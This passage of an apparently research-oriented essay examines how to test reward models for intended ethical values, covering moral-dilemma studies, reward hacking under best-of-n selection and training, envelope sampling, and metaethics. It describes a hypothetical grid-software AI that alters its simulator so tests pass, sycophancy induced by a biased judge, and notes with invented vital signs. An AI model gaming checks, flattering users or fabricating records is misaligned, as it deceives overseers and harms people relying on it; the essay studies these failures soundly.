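| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Adding penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
| Adding six differences between groups | 76.0% |
| Adding further differences | 76.4% |
| Adding combinations of two principles | 76.4% |
| Adding combinations of three principles | 76.8% |
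| Neural network | 76.8% |

Always giving the majority's answer to each dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, though this figure comes from the same data that supplied the answers. The model's principles and their combinations include:

- Avoid swerving, and give less protection to people who cross illegally.
- Save humans before animals, with a separate and weaker rule for criminals.
- Save the young before the old, with separate weights for children against adults and adults against old people.
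- Take account of differences in sex, fitness, social status and the number of people on each side.
- Treat pregnant women and doctors differently from other people.
- Penalise illegal crossing less if everyone in the group is a child.
- If there is no crossing signal and the car is heading for a man or a large person, treat that person almost as if they were crossing illegally. If it is heading for a woman or an athlete, treat her or him as halfway between legal and illegal.

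The researchers tested the rule about criminals and the last two rules in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants. When choosing between a human and a dog, people saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans. Three of the four effects predicted for children appeared, as did all four predicted for crossings without a signal. This is good evidence that the rules describe how people respond to these dilemmas and aren't accidents of the original dataset.

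However, everything added after the first two principles raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Someone judging the model by its overall accuracy might have stopped before discovering that, in some dilemmas, it would usually kill the human to spare an animal.

The method identifies a rule only within the range of cases people answered. The dilemmas involve small groups, so they can't show whether a thousand dogs would outweigh one person. They would in the readable model if each dog adds even a small fixed amount to the score, because the preference for humans is also a fixed number of points. A rule that always puts humans first would fit the same choices. The dilemmas also don't cover creating people, taking a gamble with the whole world at stake or breaking a promise. Since the researchers pooled many people's choices, the rule may not match any one person's.

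The same procedure would suit a reward model. A tester could fit a readable rule to the model's score differences, look for cases where the rule doesn't match them, and revise the rule.

### Language models choosing who gets a kidney

The Moral Machine models were trained on the kind of choice they later had to predict. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose language models without such training, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The study compared the models' answers with those of people in earlier experiments.

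When one patient was better on every attribute, typically over 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. When the attributes conflicted, most models often chose the patient that most people had not chosen. For example, they gave more weight than people did to the number of years a patient would gain, and less to time spent on the waiting list. In the models' choices, the needs of a patient's children also often did not outweigh a difference in the number of serious crimes.

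We would expect this pattern from models that have learned which attributes count in a patient's favour but not how much weight people give each one. Clear cases can't reveal those weights. In another experiment, 289 people and the language models compared eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, drank rarely or frequently, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. All the models agreed with people about the top two kinds and the bottom two. For the four in between, people gave priority to age over drinking, while many of the models did the reverse.

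Some of the models behaved as if one attribute decided every choice. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose an older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer. Dickerson and colleagues compare this to a strict order of priority, in which no amount of a lower value makes up for a higher one. But the test can't distinguish a strict priority from a large weight. If youth is worth 5 points, and rare drinking and good health are worth 2 each, the younger patient always wins by at least 1 point. If youth were worth only 3, an old patient who is healthy and rarely drinks would beat a young one with neither advantage. A test would need more attributes, or a wider range of values, to show whether age always comes first.

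The models' choices also varied much less than people's. Across 14 choices, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, and the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. When the researchers added an option to flip a coin, people used it regularly and most of the models almost never did. These results don't show that the reward models used to train these models had the same certainty.

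Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller language models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, and tested them on ten more decisions by each person. They also fitted a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the patients.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Before, with coin flip | After, with coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
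| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

Training helped the language models a lot, but the decision tree did slightly better than any of them in the version without a coin. A language model's wider knowledge therefore seems to add little for choices with three known attributes. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model without information about who is answering can't predict both sides of a disagreement. Learning when to flip the coin was harder, and more than 60% of the trained models' flips came in cases where the person had made a choice.

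The scenarios leave out most of what matters in real kidney allocation, such as whether the organ is compatible with the patient. The human participants came mainly from Western, educated populations. Several of the language models were already old when the paper appeared, so their orders of priority may not hold for current models.

### The reasons language models give

Some researchers classify language models' explanations of their moral choices by ethical theory. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models on 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Another language model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight were deontological (based on duties or rights), such as treating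 everyone equally. The sorting agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample (an F1 score of 0.82). Each model's average score could range from −1, if all its reasons were deontological, to +1, if all were consequentialist.

| Order | Average score for reasons | Saves the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, then decision | +0.05 | 79% |
| Decision first, then reasons | +0.23 | 64% |

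The paper's abstract describes reasoning before a decision as mainly deontological, but the average score of +0.05 is close to an even balance. Models that reasoned first gave fewer consequentialist reasons, yet they more often made the consequentialist choice of saving the larger group. Across models, appeals to equality, which count as deontological, were also associated with saving more people. A tester who inferred a model's objective from its stated reasons could therefore easily be wrong.

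The decisions don't identify an objective either. The car will kill someone whichever way it goes, so a rule against killing gives no reason to prefer one side. Saving five people instead of one fits maximising total welfare, but it also fits giving each person an equal claim to rescue and favouring the larger group only to break a tie. The transplant case separates these objectives better because one option kills nobody.

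Samway and colleagues also compared 12 versions of one language model, Tülu 2 13B, that developers had trained on different sets of comparisons. The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses the implicit kind of score described earlier instead of a separate reward model. The original model scored +0.17 for its reasons and saved the larger group 57% of the time. Across the 12 trained versions, the score for reasons ranged from +0.12 to +0.41 and the share from 55% to 66%. The choice of comparisons therefore seems to affect how a model justifies its decisions. Most of the changes in the decisions themselves are small enough to be chance, since a difference of up to about 4 or 5 percentage points isn't surprising with three answers to each of 320 dilemmas.

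Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, gave five classic dilemmas to newer systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They found broad agreement on minimising harm and on fairness, and more variation in how readily the models chose an option. The study included a better-matched pair of trolley cases, in which saving five people means either pulling a lever or pushing someone off a bridge. But five dilemmas are too few to establish a rule, and Neuman and colleagues recommend repeating the prompts with one feature changed at a time.

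### Reward models on their own data and on ethical theories

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) audited a public reward model against the comparisons it had trained on. The dataset contains 160,800 pairs of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. An earlier version of the model had trained on other data but not on these pairs, so the researchers could measure what training on them changed.

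| Before training on the pairs | After | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the human choice | Agrees | 48% |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 26% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 18% |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 8% |

Agreement rose from 57% to 74%. On the other 26% of pairs, the reward model scores the rejected reply higher, even though it was given the answer. That disagreement alone isn't evidence of a wrong objective. If judges picked the better reply 74% of the time on every pair, a perfect reward model would always rank that reply first and would disagree with 26% of their choices.

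Revel and colleagues found some evidence that the human choices are partly responsible. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label each reply as helpful or not and harmless or not. The two replies received the same labels in 73% of pairs. Where the labels differed, they favoured the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times. The human choices in that last group may be mistakes, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a mistake, for example because they were trained on similar text.

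The audit also estimated what the reward model rewards. The researchers labelled every reply for 19 features and measured how the score varied with each one, holding the prompt and the other features constant. Before training on the pairs, harmless replies scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones; afterwards, they scored 2.09 points higher. Under the logistic function, a 2.09-point lead corresponds to a predicted 89% of judges choosing the harmless reply. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. When another language model reworded a sample of replies, the reward model's agreement with people dropped from 74% to 71%. Changes in how positive the replies sounded accounted for part of the drop.

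These numbers describe the training clearly, but they depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and some labels changed when the researchers used a different language model. "Harmless" is also too broad to identify an ethical objective. A reward model that scores by total welfare and one that scores by a rule against harming anyone would both usually reward harmless replies.

Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, worked more directly with ethical theories. They trained five small reward models, one for each part of ETHICS, on pairs of written justifications for a moral verdict. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the justification in each pair that better fitted the theory. In the test, a reward model was correct if it scored a justification by Gemini above one by Llama 2.

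| Reward model | Reported accuracy | Share of pairs in which Gemini's text scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Deontology | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Utilitarianism | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Virtue | 71.1% | 28.9% |
| Justice | 93.8% | 6.3% |

For virtue and justice, the researchers reversed the results after noticing that the supposedly worse justifications were more detailed. They argue that the reward models had still learned to recognise quality. The justice result is far enough from 50% to show that the reward model could reliably tell the two writers apart. But it could have done so by length, detail or style, and the test provides no evidence that it used a theory of justice. The paper is also inconsistent about which scenarios the training pairs came from, so some test scenarios may have appeared in training.

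The researchers then trained policies against the reward models, but the trained policies were only about as accurate on ETHICS as the untrained policy. The same happened when a large language model supplied the rewards directly, so the failure may not be specific to the reward models.

Neither Revel and colleagues nor Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues gave a reward model cases on which ethical theories disagree, so neither study directly compares candidate objectives. This comparison would be easy to make with the five theory-based reward models. Each could score two equally long and detailed justifications in the transplant case, one for killing the one patient and one for refusing. If, across rewordings, the utilitarian model favoured killing and the deontological model favoured refusing, the training would have produced different objectives for at least this kind of case. If all five favoured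 the same answer, their reported accuracies would probably have more to do with how Gemini and Llama 2 write than with the ethical theories.

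## Does an error on rare cases matter once a system is trained against the reward model?

A reward model's error on one case in a thousand can matter when developers use its scores to select or train a policy, because the policy will tend towards whatever the reward model overrates. The same error would hardly matter if the model only scored random cases. Underrating an answer is usually harmless, since the policy avoids that answer and loses out only if it was the best one available.

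A case can also be rare in the training comparisons but common in use. For example, a system that advises a government on support for parents would often have to consider changes in population size. It is harder to say whether an error matters when it affects answers that the system almost never gives at the start of training.

### Picking the best of many answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model overrates 1 answer in 1,000 and scores these answers above all the others. Best-of-n selection then returns an overrated answer with probability $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 1.6% for 16 answers and 63% for 1,000.

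Suppose the developers want to maximise total welfare, but the reward model scores by average welfare. A language model proposes plans for a community of ten people. In 999 plans out of 1,000, the population stays at ten and the average welfare is between 4 and 6, with every value equally likely. The remaining plan leads to a community of five people with a welfare of 8 each. Its total is only 40, but it has the highest average.

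| Plans drawn | Chance that the five-person plan wins | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 58.5 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 58.8 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 57.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 47.3 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 40.1 |

This reward model agrees with total welfare on 99.8% of random pairs of plans. Choosing the plan it scores highest from a set of random draws helps at first, because it ranks ordinary plans correctly. But the benefit peaks at 31 draws, and with 1,000 draws the chosen plan is worse than one picked at random.

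*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in practice for standard best-of-n selection. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They describe four possible outcomes as n grows, in which true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

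Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, whatever the true reward is, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets heavier. This seems too strong. Suppose the good answers are those the reward model ranks between the top 10% and the top 1%, plus those in the top 0.01%. The chance of selecting a good answer is then 9% with one draw, 71% with 25, 6% with 500 and almost 100% with 100,000, so quality changes direction twice. The theorem needs some further condition on how the true reward varies with the score. Without one, a tester can't predict the result of heavy selection from that of light selection.

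An error on rare cases still does harm, but the harm appears later. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact example in which a language model has five possible answers, with an average quality of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reward model overrates an answer with a starting probability of 0.5%, best-of-n selection raises the average quality to 0.68 as n increases, then lowers it towards 0.10. If the reward model overrates the most common answer instead, average quality falls from the start.

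### Training towards the highest scores

If training finds the best policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the new probability of each answer $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. An answer that scores 1 point more than another therefore gains on it by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$.

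*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how training against a reward model can make a rare error common. A good answer is worth 0 and bad answers are worth −1, but the reward model scores the good answer 0 and the bad ones 1. If the original model gives bad answers 0.1% of the time, the mean squared error of the scores on its own answers is only 0.004. The best policy gives bad answers 0.27% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, 13% at $\lambda = 5$ and 96% at $\lambda = 10$.

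We can bring the average error as close to zero as we like by making the bad answers rarer, but a higher $\lambda$ still makes the policy give mostly bad answers. So an average error above zero, however small, doesn't guarantee a good policy unless something also limits the optimisation.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage. Let regret be the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best one, with the drift penalty included. Then

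$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\lambda}{2} \times C \times \mathrm{Var}(h - r),$$

where $h$ is the true value of an answer. The variance measures the reward model's error on the distribution that supplied the labelled answers. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest factor by which any answer becomes more common than it was in that distribution, either in the trained policy, in the ideal one or in policies between them. In the example with $\lambda = 10$, bad answers become 957 times as common, so $C$ is 957. Multiplying the small error by this factor makes the limit too high to be reassuring.

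### The argument for catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that if a system is capable enough, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes will lead to disaster. In one hypothetical example, an AI system maintains the software for a power grid, and its objective rewards few outages and passing scores on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system raises the thresholds that trigger them and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. A system that made random changes would probably do little damage, because getting harmful changes accepted takes skill.

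They call a result catastrophic if its average value is below a threshold set between two baselines. One is a policy with no information about the world or people's values, such as a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The other is an expert maximiser of an arbitrary objective, which would rearrange the world in ways that are probably terrible for us.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the intended values the objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

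$$\text{information} \ge \frac{1}{p} \times D.$$

Here $p$ is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. $D$ grows as the threshold rises above the value of maximising an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective leads to a value of about 0.001 (including an allowance for its variation), $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 4 million bits. A single comparison provides at most 1 bit, so the developers would need at least 4 million comparisons, or 4 billion if $p$ is one in a billion. They need this many because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so they have to identify enough of them that the system can probably reach one.

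The theorem assumes that the system knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected score, and that the objective stays fixed. It also assumes that the value of one outcome is independent of the values of the others and of which outcomes are attainable. Independence between outcomes is hard to accept in ethics. If the intended objective is total welfare, we can learn something about every outcome from a few comparisons.

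Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that the required information could stay just as large, but their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same environments. A group such as "nobody comes to harm" contains a vast range of outcomes, and a capable system could nearly always reach one of them. If $p$ is close to 1 for such a group, the minimum falls to about 4 bits. The theorem is therefore a serious warning only to the extent that values fail to generalise between outcomes, which it doesn't establish.

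They also prove that limited optimisation can do better than an uninformed policy, however little information the objective contains, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. They note that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, and that the frozen system isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. It is an open question whether it would still behave as if it were maximising something.

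### When a rare error stays harmless

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study what happens during training. They analyse policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average. For answers that share no features, the rate at which an answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) grows is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

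where $V$ is the policy's average score. Because the first factor is the answer's current probability, an overrated answer that the policy almost never gives gains ground very slowly, even if its score is high.

Their Proposition 2 turns this into a guarantee, and it holds even if answers do share features. Suppose the reward model is wrong only about a certain set of answers, by at most $\Delta$. Up to training time $T$ (roughly the number of steps times the learning rate), the policy differs from one trained on correct scores by at most $\epsilon$ if the starting probability of the whole set is no more than

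$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}.$$

The difference between the policies is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. If $\Delta$ and $B$ are both 1 and we allow a difference of 1 percentage point, the starting probability can be as high as 0.7% for $T = 0.1$, but only about one in a million for $T = 1$.

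This guarantee is very cautious. In the simplest version of their setting, with just two answers, we can calculate the whole course of training. If the overrated answer starts at 0.1% and scores 1 point higher, it takes 506 units of time to reach 50%, and after one unit it has barely moved. We can compare this with the other ways of optimising by asking how much of each it takes to make an overrated answer as likely as not:

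| Method | Starting probability 1 in 1,000 | Starting probability 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | 693 draws | 693,000 draws |
| Policy gradient, 1-point lead | 506 units of time | 500,000 units of time |
| Best policy under the drift penalty, 1-point lead | $\lambda = 6.9$ | $\lambda = 13.8$ |

The results of Shang and colleagues and of Marklund and colleagues are therefore compatible. An error is harmless for a given amount of training or selection if the overrated answers start out improbable enough, but if their starting probability is above zero, enough training or selection makes them dominate. Marklund and colleagues analyse a system that has already found its best policy. Rarity gives little protection in that case, since making the answer 1,000 times rarer only doubles the pressure needed (last row of the table). Shang and colleagues analyse how the system reaches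 that policy, which may take so long that training stops first.

Best-of-n selection also ignores the size of the error as long as the answer still scores highest, so an answer that scores 0.01 too high can be selected as often as one that scores 10 too high. By contrast, under policy gradient training, an answer with a tenth of the lead in score takes ten times as long to become dominant.

A rare answer can become more likely faster if it shares features with common answers that deserve their high scores, because training raises the probability of both. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of a habit spreading in a related way. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78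 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's answers as training data strengthened the habit, a feedback loop that the analysis of policy gradients leaves out.

That analysis also assumes a single prompt, a simple type of policy and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models against 13 reward models, using another reward model to stand in for true quality. If errors on improbable answers hardly mattered, giving those errors less weight should have made a reward model's accuracy better at predicting how well training went. It didn't do so consistently, so the practical evidence for this part of the theory is weak.

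Some errors even help the policy find the best answer. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. Training on the correct scores can leave the policy stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1 leads the policy to the best answer sooner.

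### Asking for labels where optimisation leads

If optimisation makes rare errors common, developers can look for errors among the answers that optimisation favours and correct them before the final training. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling* for this. They assume the true values lie within some distance of the reward model's scores. For each answer, they calculate the highest probability it could receive from a policy optimised for any set of scores within that distance. They then sample answers in proportion to these probabilities and ask people to label them.

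For example, suppose a policy trained on the current scores gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1%. If correcting either answer's score could multiply its odds by up to 20, their highest possible probabilities are 99.95% and 17%. Allocating labels in proportion to these probabilities gives the second answer 14% of the labels instead of 1%. This allocation favours answers that the trained policy would give more often after a plausible correction to the scores, and it minimises the worst-case value of $C$ in the regret bound. Developers usually can't check the assumption about how far the scores are from the truth.

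The researchers tested the method on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer, and it could give only that answer or the correct one. The judge that scored its answers was the same model, instructed to reward agreement. Optimising for the judge's scores raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The researchers then replaced the judge's scores with correct ones for every answer they had labelled.

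| | Sampling from the original model | Envelope sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate after 256 labels | Above 33% | 2.1% |
| Error rate after 58 different answers labelled | 36.9% | 19.4% |
| Draws needed to label all 116 answers | More than 14,000 | About 450 |

The original model answered correctly 97% of the time, so most of the labels for its answers confirmed harmless scores. Half of the envelope samples were wrong answers.

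The experiment favours envelope sampling because each label corrected only the answer it belonged to, whereas a reward model might generalise from a few labelled examples of flattery to the rest. With only 116 possible answers, the researchers could also have labelled each one instead of sampling, but free text has too many possible answers for that.

A second, more realistic experiment used a language model that wrote clinical notes and a judge whose instructions rewarded complete records, including vital signs such as blood pressure. The original model invented three or more vital signs in 1.6% of its notes. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes and then trained the model. This share rose to 19.8% when the eight notes were sampled from the original model, but fell to 1.0% when they were envelope samples. The labels came from another language model,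 not from doctors.

### Where to look for hard cases

A tester can use the same idea without the full method. If 1 answer in 1,000 is of an overrated kind, a tester who labels random answers needs about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing one. The tester could instead draw 1,000 answers, label only the one with the highest score, and do this three times. This gives the same chance with three labels and 3,000 scores, and scoring an answer takes much less effort than labelling it.

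If testers look only at the highest-scoring answers, the most overrated kind can hide other kinds that are also overrated. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that labelling answers from the trained policy wasn't enough when the judge overrated several kinds of bad answer by different amounts. Testers should therefore also label the top-scoring answers from smaller samples, such as the best of 10 and the best of 100.

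Shang and colleagues provide some evidence that the source of test cases matters. A reward model's accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted the results of training much better than its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. Even so, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

Cases that philosophers designed are still useful, because a trial policy reveals only the errors it can reach. A more capable policy, or one trained for longer, may reach others. It's also unclear from a high score alone why an answer received it. If a trial policy proposes the community of five people, the reward model may be following average welfare or the welfare of the worst-off person, or it may only be rewarding the way the plan is written. Testers can separate these explanations using cases where the candidate objectives favour different answers. If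 the results point to average welfare, testers can expect a strongly optimised policy to favour smaller, happier populations elsewhere, including in plans that no trial policy has proposed.

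## What should count as the right answer to a hard case?

Suppose the tests show that a reward model follows average welfare. To call this a fault, the tester has to say which populations the model should have favoured. One argument concludes that nobody can do this:

1. To test a reward model for intended values, the tester needs the intended answer to each case.
2. On hard cases, people disagree, change their minds or have no view.
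3. If people have no settled view about a case, it has no intended answer.
4. So hard cases can't test a reward model for intended values.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, defend the even stronger conclusion that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark compares a system's answers with the truth, and they say that moral dilemmas "have no right answer, by design", because philosophers use them to bring out tensions between theories. But that use doesn't seem enough to show that the dilemmas have no right answer. A utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, but both think the question has a right answer.

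### Do people have answers to hard cases?

The first premise is true, but a tester can still find out which objective the scores follow without knowing the intended answer.

There is good evidence that people disagree and waver over hard cases. In *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, 46.6% of 927 participants called the utilitarian choice in one dilemma right, and 53.4% called it wrong. A reward model fitted to those votes would score the two verdicts only 0.14 apart.

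Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often on harder choices. So even a model that knew everyone's usual answer would be wrong up to a fifth of the time on some choices. The 404 were also the more diligent participants, since about 1,000 others missed sessions or failed attention checks. An earlier study with ten sessions, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), found that models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions.

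Some people in the larger study came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time, while other people's changes looked random. People might adopt a simpler rule because they reflected or because they got bored, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

It is less clear that people have no view. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola et al. (2022) asked whether adding a very happy or very unhappy person would make a world better or worse. Only 7 of the 376 people who passed the other checks said that such questions made no sense or that they didn't know. But people can answer a question without understanding it well. In another study in the paper, participants compared 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 with 6,000 people at 40, and only 47% recognised that the totals were equal. In *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the research, one of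 the researchers describes most people's reactions as very uninformed and often inconsistent.

The third premise is the weakest, because the developers can settle a question that divides the public. A legislature does this when it sets a speed limit, though few people think there is a correct number to discover. If developers decide that their model should score by total welfare, the population question has an intended answer, but this leaves open how they should make that decision.

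### Verdicts and reflection

The simplest approach is to let the judges' verdicts define the right answer. Anyone can check what the judges said, and the developers don't impose their own ethics on everyone else. This is also the usual practice. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of crowd workers or experts.

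LaCroix and Luccioni object that this derives an "ought" from an "is". The Moral Machine data describe what people say a self-driving car should do, and it doesn't follow that the car should do it. Developers could add a premise, for instance that cars on public roads ought to do what most of the public prefers. The inference would then be valid, but the premise is a moral claim, and people might reject it if the majority preferred to save pedestrians of high social status.

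Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare predicting moral verdicts with predicting how people answer arithmetic questions. A system that predicted the arithmetic answers perfectly would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. This is a good reason not to equate prediction with competence. However, the analogy holds only if moral questions have answers independent of what people say, and someone who defines the right answer by people's verdicts would deny that they do.

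A more practical difficulty is that the judges' verdicts don't determine a single answer. When judges disagree, the answer depends on how developers combine their verdicts. One judge may also give two different verdicts on the same case, and Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should then follow the earlier one, the later one, an average or neither.

Another approach is to ask what the judges would say after reflection. The best-known account of moral reflection is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their verdicts until they fit each other. Suppose a judge prefers a population of 10 people with a welfare of 5 over one of 20 people with a welfare of 3, and concludes that average welfare is what matters. She then realises that average welfare can favour adding miserable people, which seems plainly wrong to her. She could accept this result or look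 for a principle that fits both verdicts, such as subtracting 2 from each person's welfare before adding up the results. But that principle makes it bad to create someone with a welfare of 1, so she must decide whether to accept that. She continues until she no longer wants to change any of her principles or verdicts.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this method to AI. Developers would filter human preference data for quality, consistency and bias, then revise the judgements, the principles they give the model and the background theories in light of one another. The method treats verdicts as evidence, all of it open to revision. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, likewise says that its results can contribute to reflective equilibrium, though moral conclusions can't be deduced from them.

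Reflection seems to change some answers. Caviola et al. told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. All of them compared 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 with larger, less happy populations, on a scale from 1 (definitely the smaller population) to 7 (definitely the larger one).

| Larger population | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
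| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

In every row, the average moved towards total welfare. The change in the second row is about 2.4 standard errors if the 213 participants were split evenly between the instructions, so it probably isn't chance. But different people answered in each column, and a few minutes of hard thought is much less than reflective equilibrium requires. Even the reflective group didn't follow total welfare, which would favour the larger population in every row.

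Other studies don't suggest that reflection always pushes people the same way. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms such as "do not lie". In *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem*, 93 people compared two ways of preventing birth defects. Mosquito control protects children who will be born anyway, whereas delaying pregnancy means different children are born, so no particular child is better off. On average they favoured mosquito control, and explaining this difference to them didn't significantly change their preferences.

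The most serious objection to reflective equilibrium is that thoughtful people who start from different verdicts may reach different equilibria. The developers would then have spent much more on each judgement and would still have a disagreement to settle.

### Discovering values or defining them

A moral realist thinks there is a fact about which population is better, whatever anyone concludes after reflection. This view makes sense of moral error. People in societies that accepted slavery seem to have been mistaken, not merely to have disagreed with us. Realism can also explain why reflection should count for more than a gut reaction, since reflection may bring us closer to the facts.

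LaCroix and Luccioni point out that philosophers dispute moral realism. Some say that moral claims express emotions and are neither true nor false, and others say that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that anyone who benchmarks ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that we can know them. They are right about tests for correct ethics, but testing whether a model has the intended values requires only that someone intended them. They come close to accepting this distinction when they recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics and say whose values they mean.

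Even if moral realism is true, the tester still has to work out which labels are correct. A large majority of judges can make the same mistake, so the tester needs some reason besides their agreement to trust them.

In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Stuart Armstrong argues that procedures for learning values often partly define them. He contrasts two questions. The first is whether a teapot is orbiting somewhere between Earth and Mars, which has an answer even if nobody can check. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which Diego Maradona scored one of Argentina's goals with his hand and the referee allowed it. We know all the relevant facts about the match, so the answer depends on whether "winning" means the official result or winning within the rules.

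Researchers often describe value learning as if people had a true reward function $R$ and a procedure $P$ estimated it. Armstrong thinks most of them are proposing $P$ as a definition of human values. He advises them to ask whether it is a good definition, just as we might ask whether the official result is a good definition of victory when referees can conceal cheating. He gives the same advice even if realism is true, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of $R$ to aim for.

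The table above illustrates his point. For 100,000 people at a happiness of 70, developers would find a slight average preference for the smaller population if they asked for gut reactions, and for the larger if they asked for careful thought. If there is no further fact about which instruction reveals people's real values, developers partly decide those values when they write the instructions.

A procedure alone can't define the right answer, because it could then never be wrong. Developers could toss a coin and declare the result right, and we would have to rely on values we already hold to reject it. The most plausible view is that people's existing judgements settle many ordinary cases, which any acceptable procedure must get right, while the choice of procedure has more influence on hard cases. A tester should therefore report the procedure with the result, for instance that the model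 agrees with most judges who had ten minutes and heard the main arguments.

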